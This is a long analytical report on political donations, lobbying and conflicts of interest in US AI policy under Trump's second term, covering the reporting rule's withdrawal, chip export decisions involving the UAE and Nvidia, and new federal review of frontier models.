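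OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* reports that he said Trump "will lead our country into the age of A.I." and that he was eager to support the president's efforts to keep America ahead. Days before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a start-up Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Trump's order ending Biden's AI policies came nine days after that gift, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*.

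However, Tools for Humanity is not a frontier AI company. It scans people's irises to give them a digital identity and is tied to a cryptocurrency, which it did not offer to Americans until spring 2025. It had its own reasons to want a friendlier government, apart from anything Altman wanted for OpenAI.

The next gifts came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. Reports differ on the amounts. Raw Story reports a combined $9 million in March 2025, while The New Republic reports $500,000 each in February and another $5 million in March. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*, gives a total of $12 million from the firm and its two founders since the inauguration. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, Tesla and SpaceX, gave $5 million in June, the month of his public quarrel with Trump.

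Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna made by far the largest of these gifts to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. Federal Election Commission (FEC) records show that they gave a combined $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, so the couple gave about a quarter of the total. Brockman has described their political giving as support for policies that advance American innovation.

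| Date | Government and party decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs order 14110 | – |
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel it | – |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises repeal | Andreessen and Horowitz announce their support for Trump |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes the rule | – |
| By November 2024 | – | Musk spends over $250 million to help elect Trump |
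| December 2024 | – | Altman gives $1 million to the inaugural fund |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes order 14110 | Tools for Humanity gives $5 million days before |
| February–June 2025 | – | Andreessen, Horowitz and Musk give to MAGA Inc. |
| September 2025 | – | The Brockmans give $25 million |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws the rule | – |

The public learned of these gifts late. MAGA Inc. reported to the FEC only twice in 2025, a year without federal elections, so the January gift from Tools for Humanity did not appear in a filing until the end of July. Bloomberg Government reported the Brockmans' much larger gift on 2 January 2026, after the department had withdrawn the rule, so critics could have cited only the Tools for Humanity gift before the withdrawal.

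### Advisers and lobbyists

Trump also gave government posts to people from the industry. Musk oversaw cuts to the federal workforce in the first months of the term. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's "AI czar", and Sriram Krishnan joined from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. Michael Kratsios, who had worked at the AI company Scale AI, became the president's science adviser. Sacks argued that regulation would slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, Section 208, applied to Sacks, but the White House issued written waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy despite some of his investments.

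Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 but kept his access to the president. He and Kratsios lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) found that only one of the council's first appointees was a scientist and that most of the other seats went to billionaires and people from big technology and cryptocurrency companies.

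An episode in May 2026 suggests how much influence that access brought. The White House had prepared an order giving the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release, in a review that the draft called voluntary. On the day of the signing, Trump decided not to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites a Politico report that Sacks had called him that morning to warn that the measure would slow innovation and help China. *The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called. Musk denied this, saying the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. If Politico's account is right, a call from a trusted former adviser was enough to halt the order, and a gift isn't needed to explain the decision.

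Spending on lobbying has grown too. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds up the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia. They spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

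Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that the companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. A company's lobbying total doesn't show what it asked for. The lobbying sums are also small compared with the donations. Three companies' combined lobbying for a quarter cost less than a third of the Brockmans' gift.

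### Did the gifts buy the withdrawal?

The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order before the Commerce Department proposed the rule. Its July 2024 platform said, "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Trump had made the same promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, before any of the gifts described above.

This makes the timing weak evidence of a purchase. Suppose a president who had campaigned on the repeal would carry it out 95 per cent of the time without gifts, and every time if someone had paid for it. Seeing the repeal then multiplies the odds of a purchase by only about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). The repeal would be strong evidence only if Trump had been unlikely to carry it out unpaid.

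The gifts made after 20 January 2025, including the Brockmans' $25 million, could not have caused the repeal unless somebody had promised them in advance. They could still have helped stop the department from reviving the rule, but only if officials were seriously considering a final version under a president who had revoked the order behind it. Nobody has produced evidence that they were. The Lever reported, according to Raw Story, that the rule remained "under consideration" until December, but that may mean only that it was still on the list.

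The cost of the rule does not explain gifts of this size either. BIS expected all the companies together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on compliance, which at an illustrative $200 an hour is $1 million a year. Every covered company would have saved its share, including those whose executives gave Trump nothing. It seems more likely that someone who gives $25 million wants a president's goodwill on many matters, such as power plants, chips, government contracts and state laws. However, an executive who feared the rule as a first step towards licensing might have valued its defeat at much more than the compliance savings.

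That explanation is not very reassuring. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so donors in 2025 were not paying for his re-election. Bloomberg Government describes the money as help for Republicans trying to keep Congress, but some donors may have wanted to be on good terms with Trump. The *McDonnell* test requires a gift to be connected to a specific decision, which is hard to show when the gift buys general goodwill.

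Sceptics also argue that even if nobody buys a decision, money may help choose who makes it. Reuters reports that technology companies and executives gave over $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and MAGA Inc., most of it probably from Musk. If that spending decided the election, it caused the repeal as surely as a bribe would have, and did so legally. But nobody can show that it decided the election. Kamala Harris's campaign raised more than Trump's, and voters cared far more about prices and immigration than about AI.

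A comparison with the nursing-home industry gives only limited support to the case against the AI donors. AlterNet's *Nursing homes gave Trump millions*, which relays *The New York Times*, describes nursing-home companies that gave MAGA Inc. nearly $4.8 million from August 2025 and then lobbied Trump over lunch at his golf club. The administration later threw out a rule requiring more staff. These donors are known to have asked the president for the decision they wanted, which is not true of the AI donors. But Congress had already suspended the staffing rule until 2034, in a law Trump signed in July 2025, so the main decision came before the donations, as it did in the AI case.

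Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* gives a broader count. At the start of Trump's second term, at least 104 technology companies faced at least 142 federal investigations or enforcement actions, and the administration has since withdrawn or halted 47 of them, a third. Public Citizen also reports that the companies whose cases stopped, along with their executives and investors, spent $1.2 billion on political influence. A comparison with companies that spent little would help show whether the money mattered. If the administration had also dropped a third of those companies' cases, a general dislike of regulation would explain the pattern, but if it had dropped very few, the money would look much more important.

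Based on the public evidence, the gifts probably did not cause the repeal. Messages between donors and officials could change that assessment, as could a Commerce Department witness who remembered that work on a final rule stopped in the autumn of 2025.

### What research finds about money and policy

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 paper by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had given to campaigns, but each office was randomly assigned a request that described them either as local donors or only as local constituents. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when the request mentioned donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part in 12.5 per cent of those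 cases, against 2.4 per cent when the request mentioned only constituents.

The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference is hard to explain any other way. But the experiment measured meetings, so it cannot show whether any official changed a vote. It also involved ordinary local donors and members of Congress, whereas Brockman gave $25 million to a president's super PAC. If anything, a larger gift would probably get a donor more access.

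AI investors certainly wanted access. The technology writer Masnick (2026) recounts that when Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump in July 2024, they complained at length that Biden would not meet them. They had met Trump, as well as Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, tested whether companies get a financial return on donations to candidates. The researchers compared companies that had supported narrow winners with companies that had supported narrow losers. The outcome of a very close election is nearly random, so the two groups should be otherwise alike. If donations bought valuable favours, the share prices of the first group should have risen relative to those of the second. The researchers found no such gain, either in this comparison or in a second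 test that used prediction markets. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average benefits.

This is good evidence that corporate donations do not routinely buy large favours, but weaker evidence about donations to MAGA Inc. The law limits what a company's political committee may give a federal candidate to $5,000 per election, and nobody would expect much in return for that. An average can also hide a few very profitable deals. The method works only for companies with a share price, which OpenAI did not have in 2025, and it would miss any favour that helped a whole industry equally, as the end of the reporting rule did.

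Two other studies are about AI companies' influence on policy in general. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape what officials think the problem is, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies controlling the information officials receive.

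Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how often it succeeds. The last of those channels bears directly on the reporting rule. Without compulsory reports, officials depend more on what companies choose to tell them, which makes it easier for the industry to shape the next attempt at regulation.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn from earlier research and media reports. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what counts as knowledge, and attempts to escape or reinterpret existing law. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

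The Republican platform and Sacks also argued that regulation stifles innovation, but someone can say that because he believes it. Birhane and colleagues counted what journalists had reported, so their totals depend on which stories newspapers chose and how the annotators read them. Their list of 27 mechanisms would help an investigator of the reporting rule decide where to look, but a match would not establish that the mechanism changed the outcome.

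### Who could have restored the rule

Congress could have imposed the same duty by statute after January 2025 but had not done so by early October 2026. Courts could do little, because no statute obliged the Commerce Department to finish the rule, and a member of the public who sued would have struggled to show the personal injury that federal judges require. In September 2025, California passed its own disclosure law for frontier developers, which partly overlaps with the withdrawn rule.

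The White House changed course because of a new AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. It alarmed national security officials in the spring of 2026, and the administration began to plan the kind of oversight it had rejected. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, quotes one journalist who also credited Sacks's departure and new regulation abroad. Trump abandoned the May order, but in June, about seventeen months after he revoked Biden's order, the administration said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for voluntary tests before release.

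The donors did not get lasting relief from government restrictions either. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. Under Biden's rule, they would at least have known in advance what to report and when.

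## Chip export decisions, the Trump family's Emirati investor and Nvidia

Under the withdrawn reporting rule, officials would have learned about large training runs but could not have stopped them. Export controls are stronger. Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and most of those chips come from a few American designers. Nvidia alone held more than 90 per cent of the market in July 2025 (Mukherjee, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, 2025). Chips are physical goods, so they are harder to copy than a model's weights. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a Commerce Department licence to send the most advanced chips to China. An official can hold back a foreign AI programme by refusing a licence, without proving that anyone has done harm.

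Two sets of decisions in Trump's second term loosened these controls, benefiting the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither is a frontier AI company, so the decisions are only indirect evidence of how officials would treat one. But both are rich and strategically valuable to the United States, a combination that worries sceptics.

### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

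Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Their partners were Steve Witkoff, a property developer who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and two of Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan secretly agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for a reported $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and the chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026.

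*American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, makes the fullest case against the deal but relies heavily on press accounts. Citing the *Journal*, it says Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs received at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

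In a second transaction, in May 2025, MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, used World Liberty's digital coin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty issues each coin in return for a dollar, invests the dollar and keeps the interest for as long as the coin stays in circulation. At a 4 per cent return, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, by a Bloomberg estimate that the Democrats quote.

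Biden's administration had mostly refused to let the UAE buy the chips it wanted, because American officials feared that China would gain access to them through G42. On 13 January 2025, three days before the World Liberty purchase, Biden's Commerce Department announced caps on AI chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the caps on 13 May. Within days the two governments announced a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November the department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 chips, about a third of its yearly share under the agreement.

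Some members of Trump's National Security Council objected to the sales and wanted tighter limits, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Trump dismissed six of the council's staff after meeting Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, and David Sacks then took a central role in the negotiations. Another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees had been an early investor in Sacks's venture capital firm. The White House said that Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal.

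The White House and World Liberty deny any connection between the money and the chips. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that "there are no conflicts of interest". David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, called any link with the chip decisions "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the sale of the stake. A person close to Witkoff said that officials had briefed him on the G42 negotiations but that he had not taken part. According to *The New York Times*, however, Witkoff supported giving the UAE the chips. World Liberty said in May 2025 that Witkoff would give up his whole stake, but a disclosure that August showed that he still had a stake. The White House said he was selling it.

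The case for a link is stronger than for the reporting rule. No campaign promise explains why Trump agreed to these sales, the sum was much larger, and the parties kept it secret. But in the same announcement, the Commerce Department authorised the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company not known to own any of World Liberty. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American chipmakers wanted the business. Rescinding the caps helped dozens of other countries too. The Democrats list the rescission among ten actions that benefited the UAE, but nobody can tell from such a list how many Trump would have taken anyway.

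Trump had a private stake in his dealings with Sheikh Tahnoon. His financial disclosure lists $57.3 million of income from World Liberty's token sales, and people who wanted something from his government by then owned a large part of the company. That is a conflict of interest, though the White House denies it. The claim that money was exchanged for chips remains an allegation.

The family has other interests in the industry. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that has reportedly invested in xAI. In December 2025 Trump Media, the social media company whose largest shareholder is the president's trust, announced a merger with a fusion developer that hopes to power AI data centres.

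### Why a prosecution would be hard

Suppose Trump and the sheikh had in fact agreed to exchange the money for the chips. Prosecutors would still struggle to convict anyone.

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, would be easier to use than the bribery statute, but it exempts the president. It does apply to Witkoff and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and it applied to Sacks except where his waivers covered him. It treats the investments of an official's spouse and minor children as the official's own, but not those of adult children, so the shares of Witkoff's grown sons would not disqualify him. The stake he still held might, but prosecutors would have to show that he took part in the chip negotiations and that their outcome would directly and predictably affect World Liberty's value.

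Bribery law covers the president, and a payment to a family company can count as a bribe. One difficulty for prosecutors is that Trump had not yet taken office when the investors signed. The statute also covers people "selected" for office, but it defines them as people who have been nominated or appointed, so his lawyers could argue that it excludes a president-elect. Prosecutors could respond by relying on money that arrived after the inauguration, such as the income from USD1.

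A larger obstacle is *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for private conduct. Accepting money for a family company is private, but rescinding export caps and negotiating with a foreign government are official acts.

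The justices disagreed about how prosecutors could prove bribery under this rule. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion barred them from using a president's official acts as evidence, even when the charge concerns private conduct. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the opinion but not that part, arguing that a jury in a bribery trial needs to hear both what the official received and what he was supposed to do in return. Roberts replied in a footnote that prosecutors could use the public record to show that the president performed the act, and could present evidence of what he demanded or accepted for it. But they could not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers to examine the act itself. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a president who took a bribe for a pardon would be immune.

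Under Roberts's footnote, a jury in the Emirati case could see the announcement of the chip agreement and World Liberty's bank records. It probably could not hear a dismissed National Security Council official describe how Trump had overruled the staff, or read the staff's memos objecting. Such testimony and memos often connect a payment to a decision. No president has stood trial for bribery, so it is uncertain how much evidence the footnote would let prosecutors use.

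The immunity doesn't extend to Witkoff, Trump's sons or the investors, but Trump can pardon them for federal crimes. The Justice Department has a long-standing policy against prosecuting a sitting president. Prosecutors have five years to charge bribery, so for a payment in January 2025 they would have about a year after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The Justice Department has also lost many of the lawyers who specialise in corruption cases. Its Public Integrity Section, created in 1976 after Watergate to handle political corruption, had more than 30 lawyers at the start of 2025. That February, several of its leaders resigned rather than obey an order to drop the corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. Others left or were transferred, and within months only a handful of lawyers remained. The regional US attorneys' offices can still bring bribery cases, but they answer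 to the same attorney general, whom the president can dismiss.

The Constitution's foreign emoluments clause forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress, so a violation doesn't require proof that they did anything in return. Lawyers dispute whether the clause covers ordinary business income, and Trump could argue that Sheikh Tahnoon's investors were not the Emirati state. The clause is also hard to enforce. In Trump's first term, an appeals court held that individual members of Congress could not sue under it, and the Supreme Court ordered two other cases dismissed as moot after he left office. That leaves enforcement to Congress as a whole, which can investigate, withhold its consent or impeach.

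### How Nvidia got permission to sell to China

Trump once considered breaking up Nvidia. He told an audience in July 2025 that he had wanted to give the company some competition until he "found out it's not easy in that business". His aides had explained how long Nvidia's rivals would need to catch up. This counts as accommodation even if nobody paid him, because the company's technical lead was reason enough to leave it alone.

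Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent that spring and summer lobbying over chip sales to China. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales there of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Huang met Trump at Mar-a-Lago and later in the Oval Office, and within days of the second meeting officials told Nvidia that they would allow the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said the chips had been a "negotiating chip" in talks meant to secure rare-earth minerals from China (interview quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). In August the White House announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from certain chips sold in China.

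Huang next sought permission to sell better chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that he discussed export controls with Trump on 3 December 2025 and then met Republican senators in private. He argued that the restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would refuse deliberately weakened chips. Five days later Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

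The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that officials would review licences for such exports to China case by case, rather than presume they should be refused. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The administration also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan and had to enter the United States for testing, so the Treasury would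 collect more tariff revenue if the department approved more exports.

Nvidia has also given $25 million to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Trump had Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from about $1 million a year earlier. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio by computer to match stock indexes and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. That addresses suspicions of insider trading, but he would still gain from any decision that raised Nvidia's share price.

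Officials approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. If each approved chip performed about 10^15 operations a second, as an Nvidia H200 can, together they would have had more than eight times the computing power that made a single cluster reportable under Biden's withdrawn rule.

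Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia replied that the licences had strict conditions and covered limited volumes. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals seem to have done less harm than their size suggests, but by May Congress had passed no legislation that would have prevented the shipments.

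### The Megaspeed investigation

Export licences do little if smugglers can get the chips anyway. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspected that some had gone on to China. Serving Chinese customers from data centres outside China was not in itself illegal. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations.

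The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected one of the company's sites with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the same month, according to a joint statement by Commerce and Justice in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

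Two months later Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, e-mailed the investigators to ask for information and said Kessler had authorised him to contact them. They refused to meet him, and Kessler told them to keep working by the book. But Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that supervisors told staff to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company. People familiar with the matter said no other company had this arrangement. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

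The transfer may have been innocent, because prosecutors often ask regulators to stand aside while they build a criminal case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the sequence of events doesn't establish that Nvidia caused the transfer or received favourable treatment. The Justice Department has since subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, although a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that prosecutors do not regard the company as a target.

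The delay is harder to defend, because Commerce can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which makes exports to it subject to a licence, without a conviction. Other agencies had proposed listing Megaspeed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang*, but the department did not act. It finally listed the company on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection and less than four weeks after *The New York Times* reported Alice Huang's alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

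House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as head of the department. His sons run Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead. *The New York Times* reported that a Cantor client is to operate a data centre in Malaysia that would rent Nvidia's computing power to a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The *Times* also reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales to China. Nobody has shown that he did so for the client, and he says he has "nothing to hide".

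On 16 November 2026, other parts of the administration closed that route with a new rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI soon cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips. The executive branch corrected itself, but only after newspapers exposed the problem and Trump's party lost the congressional elections.

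### The president and Nvidia's board

On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China denies that she was a spy, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said two weeks later that his department had reached no conclusion. The important fact for export policy was that Jensen Huang had a relationship with an executive of a large customer under investigation for smuggling and had not told his board. He admitted the relationship to employees on 8 November. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day.

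Nvidia's board, a private check on the company, had acted within two weeks of the first report. On 17 November its chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump then pressed them to change their minds, with help from Vice President JD Vance, Lutnick and Bessent. The directors voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate Huang and announced it the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," Trump told CNBC. John Coffee, a corporate governance scholar at Columbia, told Boyle, Green and Trentmann, in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, that the White House appeared to be running the board.

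The directors wanted to know whether Huang's return would endanger national security, and Trump said his administration had assured them it would not. But the FBI was still investigating Alice Huang's alleged work for China, and the board had not finished its own inquiry. Lutnick's department also decides which chips Nvidia may export. A director who resisted Lutnick might reasonably have worried about the company's next export licence, even if nobody made a threat.

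Trump publicly explained why he wanted Huang back at Nvidia. He praised the "vast amount of knowledge" in Huang's brain and worried that a Chinese company might hire him, according to WFTV's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, an Associated Press report. He also feared for the wider economy, because Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang* cites Politico sources who said Trump and Vance also valued Huang's support for open-source AI as a way to avoid dependence on Chinese models.

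South Korea's government made a similar economic argument when it paroled Samsung's Lee Jae-yong, but courts had already convicted him. Trump intervened before the investigators had finished, on behalf of a man who had not been charged with a crime.

Trump also stood to gain, because he held Nvidia shares, which rose by 31 per cent on the afternoon of the announcement. If his holdings were worth as much the day before as at the end of 2025, the rise added between $4 million and $18 million to them. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, Huang testified that he had not known about the shares and did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him. Huang had also told House investigators about his disappearing messages with Trump, which could make any private understanding between them harder to prove or rule out. The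 economic and strategic motives seem enough to explain what Trump did, and they would apply equally to a frontier AI company whose founder seemed irreplaceable.

### What Congress did

Many members of Congress had opposed the chip sales well before the scandal, but they had not managed to pass a law. In late 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored it, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for another bill to restrict chip sales, the AI Overwatch Act, despite White House opposition, but the bill had still not become law ten months later. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House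 Foreign Affairs* (2026) identifies the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, as the bill's author.

Mast used a different power on 19 November 2026, when he released the Commerce Department's licensing records for AI chips. Such records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allowed him to disclose them. Michael McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican, set a precedent in 2021 when he published licences worth more than $100 billion for suppliers of two blacklisted Chinese companies (Asia Times, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses*, 2021). The department complained at the time that an "arbitrary snapshot" could politicise licensing. Without Mast's release, voters would not have known how many chips the department had approved.

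In December, Huang and Teter testified in private to two House committees, and members said afterwards that Teter had contradicted his chief executive. Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew".

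The senators also voted to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear. He agreed to testify in public on 17 December, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Scott and others signalled that they would also subpoena Nvidia's directors. Scott and the other Republicans were challenging a president of their own party. Democrats had won both chambers in November and were due to take over the committees soon. The Republican majority had not given World Liberty comparable scrutiny. Elizabeth Warren, who had called World Liberty's Emirati deal corruption, was to become chair of the Banking Committee in January.

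Scott also approved adding three chip bills to the defence bill on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips of the Blackwell class, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
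| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including equipment from foreign suppliers such as ASML |

An earlier draft of the AI Overwatch Act would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The 18-month block does not challenge Trump much, because he has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. It would not by itself end the case-by-case licensing of H200s, which Huang had lobbied for. While it lasts, its main effect would be to stop Trump from reversing his position on the newer chips, as he did on the H20.

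The three measures had by then survived the talks to reconcile the House and Senate versions of the defence bill, when the White House usually lobbies for last changes. In early December 2026 both chambers still had to pass the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

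## The federal limits on releasing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department had been approving chip sales to China, but in June 2026 it barred foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the White House got OpenAI to hold back its newest models too. The administration had opposed AI regulation since its first day, but within one month it restricted two of the leading developers.

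### The voluntary review

After refusing to sign an order on AI security in May, Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before its developer shares it with other partners, down from 90 in the May draft, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

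*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the lead to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They consult the Commerce Department and several White House advisers on the work. Trump gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

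They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before the later public release.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but nobody can sue to enforce it. The disclaimer only stops officials from citing this part of the order as a source of licensing power. They keep whatever powers Congress has given them elsewhere, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

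### The directive to Anthropic

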